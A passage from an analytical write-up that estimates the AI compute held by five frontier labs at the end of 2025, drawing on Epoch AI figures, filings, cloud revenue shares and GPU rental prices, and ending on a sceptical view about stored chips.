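Epoch AI's survey provides good evidence that much of the capacity arrived well into 2025. The Indiana campus had no capacity in May, about 300,000 H100e by late June and 470,000 by December 23. The Mississippi site had none in March and 210,000 H100e by late June. Anthropic's bill for 2025 would therefore include only about half a year of most of this compute and almost nothing for the last 170,000 H100e in Indiana.

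But OpenAI was also growing quickly, so the comparison has to use each lab's spending rate at the end of the year. Anthropic's spending rose from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025. Steady growth would put its annual rate at about $10.8 billion by the end of December, which is 44% of OpenAI's. The true rate may have been somewhat higher. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $12 billion a year. Spending was still rising, so the rate at the end of December was probably no more than about $12 billion.

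A lower price would have to explain most of the rest. OpenAI's $24.4 billion and 1.74 million H100e imply that it paid about $1.60 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic could have rented only 770,000 H100e for $10.8 billion, or about 860,000 for $12 billion. To have had 1.19 million, it would have had to pay $1.03 to $1.15 per H100e-hour, 28 to 36% less than OpenAI.

A discount of that size is possible. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's newest TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than an Nvidia GB200 of similar speed. That is the owner's cost, though, and Google or Amazon may keep some of the saving when they rent chips to Anthropic. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips, which would not get this discount, so its custom chips would need to be more than a third cheaper to bring the average down by a third.

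The reported spending could also be too low. Epoch AI bases its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 costs on press reports of the company's December 2025 projections, which included a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The prospectus that Anthropic later filed for its stock-market listing shows an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. An operating loss includes costs that the earlier measure leaves out, so the difference is not necessarily extra compute.

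More recent data suggest that any error is modest. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If spending grew steadily between those points, it would have been $7 to $8 billion in 2025, slightly more than the reported $6.8 billion.

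Overall, the spending evidence favours the lower half of Epoch AI's interval, between about 0.85 and 1.2 million H100e. A total much below that range is hard to reconcile with Project Rainier. If Anthropic had only 770,000 H100e and used all the capacity at both Amazon sites, its Nvidia chips and TPUs would make up only 90,000, and Epoch AI believes Anthropic rented significant numbers of both.

Anthropic almost certainly had less compute than OpenAI, even though the intervals around the estimates overlap. OpenAI spent more than twice as much on compute and raised about 50% more money in 2025. The overlap also overstates the chance that Anthropic was ahead, because some possible errors would shift both estimates in the same direction. For instance, if the memo's gigawatt figures include cooling, both totals are too high, but OpenAI's is still larger.

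### xAI

xAI's chips can be added up almost directly. Its main site at the end of 2025, Colossus 1, held 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, according to company statements, or about 276,000 H100e at 2.53 H100e per Blackwell. The first phase of Colossus 2, with 110,000 Blackwells, came online by October 2025 and added about 278,000 H100e, bringing the total to about 554,000. Epoch AI assumes that xAI used all of it, because SpaceX did not begin renting out parts of Colossus until 2026.

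SpaceX's filings suggest that little of its own compute was outside these two sites. SpaceX wrote in its May 2026 prospectus that the two sites provide about 1.0 GW in total, and it later reported the same capacity for the whole company as of March 31.

xAI also rented some compute from other companies. In 2024 it trained Grok 2, one of its language models, on 20,000 H100s from Oracle, and it may have kept them, since large cloud contracts often last several years. At $2 an hour, those chips cost about $350 million a year. SpaceX does not report its cloud spending separately, so Epoch AI works out limits from other items in the prospectus:

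- Research and development at SpaceX's AI division cost $1.18 billion in 2024. This includes staff, data and the social network X, so xAI's cloud bill was probably lower, at $300 million to $1 billion a year.
- Spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025. Much of that was probably wear on networking equipment and buildings.
- xAI was therefore probably spending $1 to $2 billion a year on cloud compute in 2025, and almost certainly less than $3 billion.

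At $2 an hour, $1 to $2 billion would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e for a year. The model uses a range of 30,000 to 120,000 for rented compute and smaller sites, with a median of 61,000. Adding that median to the 554,000 at Colossus gives 615,000. Even if xAI had spent $3 billion on renting compute, its total would have been about 725,000 H100e, still below the bottom of Anthropic's interval.

The main remaining uncertainty is when the second phase of Colossus 2 started running. This phase added another 110,000 Blackwells and was online by April 2026. The institute's model based on satellite images shows only the first phase in January. A later run of the xAI model includes a one-in-three chance that part of the second phase was running at the end of December. The median from that run is 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The possible early start mostly raises the top of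 that interval, and xAI remains well behind OpenAI and probably behind Anthropic.

Colossus also helps show whether companies quote IT power or whole-facility power. With the second phase running, the chips at the two sites would need about 0.83 GW of IT power, based on the per-chip figures Epoch AI applies to OpenAI. If the facilities draw 1.2 times their IT power, the total is 0.99 GW, almost exactly what SpaceX reported, so SpaceX may have been quoting whole-facility power. OpenAI may define its capacity differently, but the match is some reason to give more than a 10% chance that its figure also covers the whole facility. If it does, the same ratio would lower OpenAI's total to about 1.45 million H100e, which is still within the estimate's interval.

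### Models served by Amazon, Google and Microsoft

The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on whether they include the chips that cloud companies use when they sell access to the labs' models. Epoch AI includes this compute only for Anthropic, which pays for it.

Anthropic's sales through its cloud partners can be estimated from what it paid them. Epoch AI cites a report that the partners received $360 million as their share of these sales in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's total revenue of $4.5 billion. The same report said that Anthropic gives them about half of its gross margin on these sales, meaning half of what remains after the cost of serving the models. If that margin is 40 to 80% of revenue, the partners receive 20 to 40% of revenue, so $360 million corresponds to $0.9 to $1.8 billion in sales through them.

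The institute settles on roughly $1 billion, near the bottom of that range, which implies that the partners received more than a third of revenue. This fits an earlier report in Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* that Anthropic told some investors Amazon's percentage was substantially higher than the 20% in OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft.

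Sales of $1 billion would be about 20 to 25% of the revenue from running Anthropic's models. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, so serving these customers took only about 10% of its total compute, or 120,000 H100e. Excluding that compute would reduce Anthropic's total to about 1.07 million H100e. This assumes that OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW includes these chips, which is unclear.

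OpenAI's total leaves out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for customers of its cloud, Azure. Epoch AI's high estimate is that this compute equalled about 25% of OpenAI's own, or 435,000 H100e, which would raise OpenAI's total to 2.18 million H100e. The amount is uncertain. Earlier, in May 2026, Epoch AI treated 25% as the likely figure and 50% as the upper limit.

The table compares the published totals with two ways of treating the labs alike.

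| Treatment of models served by other companies | OpenAI (million H100e) | Anthropic (million H100e) | Anthropic's total as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them only for Anthropic, as published | 1.74 | 1.19 | 68% |
| Leave them out for both | 1.74 | About 1.07 | 61% |
| Count them for both | Up to 2.18 | 1.19 | 55% or more |

Treating this compute the same way for both labs widens OpenAI's lead, whether it is counted or left out. Counting it is better for measuring how much of the world's hardware runs their models, while leaving it out is better for judging how much compute each lab could switch to research.

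The labs disagree about whether Anthropic should count all of these sales as its own revenue. OpenAI estimated that its own accounting rules would have cut about $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion annualized revenue in early 2026. Epoch AI infers that, if this estimate is right, somewhat more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue was coming through other companies' clouds by then. In April 2026, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models.

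## How much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their frontier AI labs?

Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but neither company publishes how much of it goes to its frontier lab. Epoch AI estimates about 1.58 million H100e for Google DeepMind and just under 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs. These are the least certain of its five estimates, because Epoch multiplies the parent company's compute by a share that is partly guesswork. The upper bound of each 90% interval is more than 2.5 times the lower bound, compared with 1.7 times for OpenAI.

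### Google DeepMind

Google owned about 5 million H100e, three-quarters of it in TPUs. Epoch AI gets from there to DeepMind in four steps:

- About 69% of Google's chips were already running, which gives 3.42 million H100e.
- Half of this, 1.71 million, went to Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to other organisations. DeepMind's models used about 35% of Cloud's half, or 0.60 million.
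- The other 1.71 million went to Google's own research and products. DeepMind's research and models used about 57% of that, or 0.97 million.
- Together, DeepMind had about 1.57 million H100e, or 46% of Google's running compute.

The median across Epoch AI's random draws is slightly higher, at 1.58 million, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

Google has disclosed only one of the three shares, Cloud's. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that "just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute" would go to Cloud in 2026. She repeated the estimate at a conference in March, according to a transcript from Alphabet (2026). For 2025, Epoch AI relies on a press report that Google expected to give Cloud around half. Ashkenazi did not say whether she was measuring electricity, money or computing power. On the earnings call she was answering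 a question about capital spending, so she may have meant new capacity rather than the whole fleet.

Cloud's share has little effect on DeepMind's total, because DeepMind gets a large part of both halves. If Cloud's share were 60%, the total would fall only to about 1.5 million H100e. The two shares that Google has not disclosed affect it much more.

#### DeepMind's share of Cloud

Some of Cloud's compute counts towards DeepMind because it runs Gemini for businesses. The rest serves customers who rent chips, such as Anthropic, or who run other developers' models. Epoch AI estimates an upper limit for the Gemini part by comparing Google with its competitors. The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures ranked Google third in sales of AI to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers. Google therefore probably used less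 than 1 million H100e to run Gemini for businesses, or roughly half of Cloud's compute or less. The 35% figure is a guess below that limit, with a range of 20 to 60%.

Google's usage figures don't help much in estimating its AI lab's share of compute. According to Alphabet, business customers were sending Gemini models more than 10 billion tokens a minute by early 2026, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. But the company had cut the cost of serving each unit of Gemini's output by 78% during 2025, so the extra traffic may have needed few extra chips.

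#### DeepMind's share of internal compute

The best evidence on DeepMind's research is the "Alphabet-level activities" line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. This line consists mainly of shared AI research and development, but also includes philanthropy, legal costs and some fines. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on it in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the AI part was running at $15 to $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. OpenAI spent a similar amount on research and development that year, about $19 billion, of which roughly $8 billion was for compute. About 900,000 H100e of OpenAI's capacity went to research and development.

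Google probably gets more compute per dollar than OpenAI. It uses mostly its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so an H100e may cost it less than $1 an hour, or about $8,700 a year. If half of the Alphabet-level spending went to compute, it would pay for 1.0 to 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks this range may be too high, and concludes only that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100e for research.

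Even 1 million is slightly more than the 0.97 million calculated above for DeepMind's entire internal use, which also includes the Gemini app, with more than 750 million monthly users, and the AI-written summaries in Google Search. The accounts therefore suggest a share above 57%, unless staff, data and other costs are well over half of the spending.

An estimate from SemiAnalysis would raise the share further. The firm put DeepMind's training, which presumably includes research, at about 40% of all Google's compute. That would be nearly 1.4 million H100e, about 1.5 times what OpenAI used for research. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. If Cloud gets 50% and DeepMind's training gets 40%, only 10% is left for the Gemini app, AI in Search, advertising, YouTube, Maps, translation and self-driving cars. Google earned about $82 billion from advertising in the last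 quarter of 2025, and it uses AI to choose and rank the ads. Either the 40% is too high, or SemiAnalysis and Ashkenazi were measuring different things.

Many other uses compete for Google's compute, which is the main reason to doubt that DeepMind's share is very high. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of internal compute at 40 to 80%, and SemiAnalysis's figure would require 80% for training alone. DeepMind would have more than half of Google's total only if the Cloud chips running Gemini provided more compute than the internal chips doing other work. In the central case, the Cloud chips provide 0.60 million H100e and the internal chips 0.74 million, so DeepMind has slightly less than half.

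### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta has no equivalent of Google Cloud, so its calculation needs only one share, plus a small addition for rented chips:

- Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, about 1.84 million from Nvidia and the rest from AMD.
- About 74% of this was running, or 1.72 million.
- The lab used about 52% of the running chips, or 0.89 million.
- It also had about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity.

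The total is about 1.0 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.61 to 1.64 million.

#### What the other half does

Most of Meta's remaining AI compute probably runs *recommender systems*, which choose the posts and ads that people see on Facebook and Instagram. A recommender predicts how likely a user is to watch, share or click on each of many posts and ads, then shows the ones that score best. Meta's newer recommenders are large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. It also has to run them constantly, because it makes trillions of recommendations a day.

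This work pays because small improvements apply to a huge business. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, so a system that raised that revenue by 1% would bring in $2 billion a year, enough to rent about 170,000 H100e at the prices Epoch AI assumes Meta pays. How much compute Meta should devote to recommenders depends on whether larger ones keep bringing such gains. SemiAnalysis believes they do, and Meta has credited its AI recommendations with much of its growth in 2025.

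#### Evidence for the split

Meta's clearest statement is consistent with a wide range of shares for generative AI. In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would support its core business and not generative AI. But core spending includes spending unrelated to AI. If 70% of all capital spending went to AI and 51% went to the core business, the 30% unrelated to AI would all be core spending, leaving 21% for recommenders and 49% for generative AI. Generative AI would then get 70% of the AI spending. But the core business could have received much more than 51%, which would leave generative AI with far less.

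Outside estimates are closer to an even split. Industry commentators said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50 to 60% of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the lab. Meta's running compute grew by roughly 1.16 million H100e that year, so the lab's half is about 0.58 million. The lab's predecessor already had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, and Epoch AI estimates that it had about 250,000 H100e in total at the end of 2024. Adding either number to 0.58 million gives the lab 40 to 48% of Meta's running compute.

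Both outside estimates are slightly below Epoch AI's 52%. A share of 40 to 48% would give the lab about 0.8 to 0.9 million H100e, including rented chips. The main argument for a higher share is that Meta changed its priorities during 2025. It spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". But he gave no number, and Meta may have kept using the chips it bought for recommenders earlier in the year for that purpose.

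#### Rented capacity

Meta's rental deals were large but had barely started by the end of 2025. It had signed deals worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, $10 billion with Google and $3 billion with Nebius, another cloud company, and reportedly one worth $20 billion with Oracle. At full scale, these would cost about $7 to $8 billion a year.

CoreWeave's accounts show that little of this was active. In the first quarter of 2026, only two customers each provided more than 10% of its $2 billion in revenue, and these were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate. Epoch AI assumes a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running at the end of 2025, and otherwise assumes that Meta was spending $0.5 to $3.5 billion a year on it. It assigns all of the rented capacity to Meta's lab.

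### Can frontier AI be separated from the core business?

Frontier AI compute is easier to separate from other compute at Meta than at Google, because Meta's recommenders are separate models with a different purpose. But some of Meta's generative work, such as making images or video, is not clearly frontier research.

Google also uses Gemini, its family of frontier models, in advertising. Philipp Schindler, the company's business chief, said in February 2026 that Google had been introducing Gemini into its search advertising for two years, with almost one launch a month. Gemini helps interpret what people search for and rank the ads they see. A chip running Gemini to choose an ad therefore fits both what Epoch AI tries to count and what it tries to leave out. AI summaries raise a similar problem because they are part of Google Search, but Epoch AI counts them towards DeepMind.

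Epoch AI leaves the question open, arguing that its ranges for Google are wide enough to cover either definition. That is reasonable for 2025 but will become less so as Google uses Gemini more widely. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Schindler said that Google was deploying Gemini across all of its advertising infrastructure. If Gemini replaces older advertising models, DeepMind's compute could rise a lot under one definition and hardly at all under the other.

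Labs' compute is also hard to separate when one lab is another's customer. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it lacked the capacity to meet demand. The chips that process Meta's requests count towards DeepMind's compute, even if the work helps Meta develop its own AI.

### How much the shares matter

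The table shows each lab's compute if it used one-third or two-thirds of its parent's running chips. Meta's figures include 90,000 rented H100e.

| Lab's share of its parent's running compute | Google DeepMind (million H100e) | Meta Superintelligence Labs (million H100e) | Both (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.14 | 0.66 | 1.80 |
| Epoch AI's central estimates (46% and 52%) | 1.58 | 1.00 | 2.58 |
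| Two-thirds | 2.28 | 1.24 | 3.52 |

The combined total varies by 1.7 million H100e, about as much as OpenAI's compute. The labs' ranking changes too. With one-third of Google's compute, DeepMind would be roughly level with Anthropic, and with two-thirds it would be well ahead of OpenAI. Meta's lab would be close to xAI with one-third of Meta's compute and close to Anthropic with two-thirds. The highest and lowest totals are less likely than the extremes for either lab, because both shares would have to be wrong in the same direction.

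The estimate of DeepMind's compute also depends on how long Google takes to install its chips. Even if DeepMind had exactly 46% of Google's running compute, the assumed range of deployment lags would put its total anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.0 million H100e.

### Evidence from 2026

Google's disclosures in 2026 have done little to narrow the range for DeepMind. In April, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company first plans for the compute DeepMind needs to develop frontier models, and that Cloud's revenue would have been higher with enough compute to meet demand. In October, he said again that DeepMind's frontier research gets priority for computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

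SemiAnalysis reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August, after Google reorganised DeepMind's leadership and several senior researchers left. *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026) summarised SemiAnalysis's view that Cloud had won an internal contest with Gemini for compute. The two accounts could both be true, since Pichai gave no quantities and research can have first claim on compute while needing only a modest part of the total.

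Cloud's rapid revenue growth is weak evidence that its share of Google's compute has increased. Its revenue rose 48% in the last quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and 103% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue from Google's other main division, which includes Search and YouTube, rose only 11%. But Google's stock of AI chips grew about 3.7 times in 2025, so Cloud could double its revenue without a larger share of the chips. Some of Cloud's growth also comes from selling Gemini, and the chips used for those sales count towards DeepMind.

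Ashkenazi said in March that Google moves TPU capacity within the company to wherever it is needed. DeepMind's share can therefore change without an announcement, and an estimate for December 2025 may not hold for long.

Rentals will also make chip ownership a less useful starting point for estimating how much compute either company's lab uses. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026, which is about 280,000 H100e if they are Blackwells. It is not clear how much of this DeepMind will use. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Meta's 2025 rental deals would provide roughly 600,000 to 680,000 H100e at full scale, at least two-thirds as much as its lab was probably using from Meta's own fleet at the end of 2025. Meta may also begin renting out some of the chips it owns.

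## What share do the five labs use together, and who uses the rest?

The five labs used about 38% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use. The median estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100e, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for 3.5 million. The table shows these sums as shares of the world total under different deployment lags. The last column uses Google and Meta estimates recalculated to match each lag.

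| Deployment lag | World total (million H100e) | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | All five, published medians | All five, Google and Meta recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all compute sold) | 20 | 18% | 31% | – |
| Half a quarter | 18 | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| One quarter | 16 | 22% | 38% | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 | 30% | 51% | 47% |

The 51% in the bottom row is too high because the world total is based on a lag of two quarters, while the published medians for Google's and Meta's labs are based on a lag of about one. According to Epoch AI, with a two-quarter lag, about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's would have been running, instead of 69% and 74%. Google DeepMind would then have had about 1.26 million H100e and Meta's lab about 0.84 million, which would bring the five labs to 5.6 million, or 47% of the world total.

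A long lag also lowers the estimate for OpenAI to about 1.4 million H100e, which reduces the five labs' share to about 44%. Making the same adjustment for a lag of half a quarter gives about 39%. The lag therefore changes the five labs' combined share much less than it does in the simple division.

Adding the five medians slightly understates the total, because four of the five intervals stretch further above the median than below it. The middle estimate for the total is about 6.2 million H100e. The uncertainty around that estimate is a bigger issue. A rough calculation that treats the five errors as unrelated gives a 90% interval of about 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e, or 32 to 47% of 16 million. The true interval is probably wider, because some errors would affect several labs at once. The world total could also be too low. If the chips that Epoch AI leaves out, such as those Meta and Microsoft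 design, make up 10% of the world's compute, the labs' share falls to about 35%.

### What would put the labs above half?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the chips cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add up to 5 percentage points to the labs' share. Adding all 5 points to the table would count some chips twice, because the newer median for Anthropic already includes the cloud companies' chips that serve its models. Of these chips, the table omits only those Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, which were at most about 0.44 million H100e, or just under 3 points with a one-quarter lag.

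With that lag, the five labs would need 8 million H100e to reach half. If DeepMind and Meta's lab each had two-thirds of their parent company's running chips, which is near the top of the plausible range, and Microsoft's serving were also counted, the total would be 7.5 million, or 47%. The five would pass half only if OpenAI or Anthropic were also at about the top of its interval.

With a two-quarter lag, half of the world total is only 6 million. If Google's and Meta's labs had two-thirds of their parents' chips, the five labs would have about 6.1 million, even without Microsoft's serving. So the five could have used more than half only if either chips took about six months to enter use and Google and Meta gave their labs much more than the central estimates, or several estimates are too low at once.

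### Who uses the rest?

Assuming a one-quarter lag, about 9.9 million H100e outside the five labs' totals were running at the end of 2025. Less than a third of that can be assigned to a particular group of users.

| User | Compute (million H100e) | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommender systems and other work outside its lab | 0.8 | Estimate that depends on a partly guessed split |
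| Google's advertising, YouTube and other work outside DeepMind and Cloud | 0.7 | Estimate that depends on a partly guessed split |
| Chinese companies, using chips they own | Up to 1.2 | Estimate from chip sales |
| Microsoft, serving OpenAI's models | Up to 0.4 | High estimate based on revenue |
| Everyone else | About 6.7 | What remains after subtraction |

The last row includes customers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the neoclouds, along with companies, universities and governments that own chips. It also includes Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI models. Epoch AI says likely users include smaller developers of language models and companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also mentions image and sound generation, biology and robotics. These are reasonable guesses, but Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown or estimate how much each one uses.

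Google Cloud had about 1.1 million H100e that were not running Gemini, but Anthropic rented some of them, so other customers had less than that. Amazon had deployed about 0.9 million H100e of Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Anthropic was probably using 58% to 75% of these, which leaves roughly 0.2 to 0.4 million for Amazon's own models and its other customers. Amazon also owned many Nvidia chips, but how it divided them is unknown.

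Microsoft and Amazon develop their own large AI models. Epoch AI presumes that their labs use much less compute than Google's and Meta's because their models seem less advanced. This is fairly weak evidence, since a lab can use a lot of compute without producing a leading model. Epoch AI also acknowledges elsewhere that Microsoft's and Amazon's labs may have large amounts of compute.

Well-funded start-ups probably use only a small part of the remainder. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which rents Google's TPUs, raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025. If SSI spent $1 billion a year on compute at the $1.60 per H100e-hour that OpenAI seems to have paid, it could rent about 70,000 H100e. Ten such companies would use about a tenth of the compute in the last row.

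Demand for open-weight models and for media generation was growing quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes some of the rise in chip demand around the start of 2026 to the Chinese open-weight models GLM and Kimi K2.5, and some to the video model Seedance and Google's image model Nano Banana. It gives no quantities.

Rental contracts give some evidence of who uses the neoclouds' chips. SemiAnalysis found that AI labs dominate contracts of four to five years, which often cover tens of thousands of chips and make up a very large part of the neoclouds' business. Start-ups and smaller labs mostly sign for one to three years. Some hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds and pass the capacity on to a lab. Much of the neoclouds' compute therefore belongs in the five labs' totals, and "everyone else" in the table must get more of its compute from the hyperscalers than the neoclouds'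 prominence suggests.

### Are the other chips idle?

A chip can be idle because nobody has installed it, because nobody is renting it, or because the company renting it has no work for it at that moment. Each kind requires different evidence.

There is little direct evidence of how busy running chips are. The average power draw of 60 to 80% in Epoch AI's data-centre survey suggests that large sites have some idle time, but the survey covers sites that serve the leading labs as well as others, so it gives no reason to think that chips outside the labs are idle more often. Power draw is also an imperfect measure of work, because a chip can use a lot of electricity while it waits for data from memory.

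Rental prices are better evidence of whether the chips in operation have customers. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When it asked providers for as few as 64 Hoppers, half had none available, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In May, Epoch AI estimated that prices had risen about 30% during 2026 and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

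One-year contract prices are a useful indicator because they respond to demand faster than other prices. Providers seldom change their hourly on-demand prices and instead let the share of chips rented rise or fall, while the labs' long contracts fix a price for years. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps arrange rentals, so it has good access to prices but also a commercial interest.

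Later prices support the same conclusion. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of actual neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from October 1.

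The oldest chips are an exception. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that their median advertised price fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, although part of that rise may reflect a change in which chips providers list. Old chips supply little of the world's compute, so low demand for them would leave little of the total idle.

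High prices can also result from less supply. In early 2026 memory became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose. SemiAnalysis reports that some cloud operators then delayed or cancelled new installations. Rents therefore rose partly because operators added less capacity. This makes rents a poor measure of how fast demand grew, but it does not suggest that existing chips were idle.

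The share estimates are for the end of 2025, when there was probably more spare capacity than in the months that followed. In November 2025, Nvidia told investors on its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that cloud providers were "sold out" and that its installed chips were "fully utilized", but Nvidia benefits when customers expect a shortage. SemiAnalysis dates the end of the surplus somewhat later. It says operators had much more unrented capacity before late 2025 and competed on price, and that customers took most of what was left in January and February 2026. Some of the 16 million H100e was therefore available but unrented in December, though nobody has published how much.

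### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people want. It covers only Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s, which made up about 40% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, and assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

The chips handle each request in two stages. They first process the whole prompt at once, which mainly requires arithmetic. They then generate the answer one token at a time, which mainly requires fast memory, because at every step the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the stored results from processing the prompt. The time each stage takes depends on whichever resource reaches its limit first. Providers overlap the stages, so the chips can process one user's prompt while generating another user's answer.

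Epoch AI then adjusted the theoretical speeds to fit 111 real test runs. The best fit had chips reaching about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, so even a fully booked chip falls well short of its specifications. With these adjustments, the chips could write about:

- 20 billion tokens a second in response to prompts of 8,000 tokens
- 6 billion in response to prompts of 25,000 tokens, a typical length for coding agents
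- 500 million in response to prompts of 128,000 tokens

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second. The Blackwells could handle that at the short and medium prompt lengths even if every token were part of an answer, but most tokens are probably part of a prompt. With eight prompt tokens for each answer token, the ratio Epoch AI uses for Google, the 5 billion would include about 560 million answer tokens, or 3% of what the chips could generate.

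This enormous apparent surplus is weak evidence that chips were idle. Many of them were doing research or running models that don't produce text. The leading labs' best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6 and need more compute for each token. Prompt length matters even more, since lengthening the prompt from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the chips' output to one-fortieth.

Coding agents could use up the surplus fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimates that about 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers use AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as Meta's employees do, or as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion answer tokens a second. The high figure is eight times what the Blackwells could generate with the longest prompts.

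Epoch AI bases its warning of a shortage mostly on growth rates. Token use at Google and across all providers has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a fixed model has been growing about 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9-fold each year. Demand would catch up with supply in about 15 months if supply started at four times demand, and in just over three years if it started at thirty times.

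These growth rates are not fully comparable. The tenfold figure counts all tokens, including those from small and efficient models, so the compute needed to produce them has probably grown more slowly. Supply has also grown faster than 3.4-fold for some uses, such as running agents, where capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A tenfold rise in demand for agents would still outpace that growth.

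Some labs were already limiting customers' usage. In March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on them. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding tool was rising quickly. In the same article, the compute researcher Lennart Heim argued that labs prefer limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product.

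These limits show a shortage at particular companies but do not rule out spare chips elsewhere, since a lab cannot use capacity that another company owns or has under contract. Rental prices are better evidence about the whole market, because an owner with idle chips could have made money by renting them out.

### Chips without power

Rents can still be high while many chips are idle, if the idle chips are not installed. A chip in a warehouse supplies no compute, so it does not lower the price of compute from running chips.

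Amazon is the clearest example of a company storing AI chips it can't yet run. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), citing internal emails that Business Insider obtained, reports that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that. Amazon stored racks in warehouses because some of its American data centres lacked the electricity to run them. One of its teams complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them.

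Amazon used to take ownership of racks only once they were ready at a data centre, but now does so earlier to secure its supply. A spokesperson called storing finished racks near their destination "best business practice". The time between sale and first use can now be longer, so assuming a fixed deployment lag is less reliable for 2026 than for 2025.

The compute involved is a small share of the world's total. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $43,000 for a B300, Amazon's planned deliveries from August to October would contain about 256,000 chips, or 650,000 H100e. The true number is probably lower, because racks also include other equipment. Even if Amazon had installed none of these chips by the end of October, they would be about 1.5% of the roughly 42 million H100e that chipmakers had sold worldwide. Other companies may be storing chips too, but many would have to do so on a similar scale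 for stored chips to account for most of the compute outside the labs.

### The sceptics' case

Ed Zitron, a writer who has long argued that AI is a financial bubble, believes that storing chips is typical. He argues in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that almost all of Nvidia's growth comes from speculative purchases by companies that take years to install the chips.

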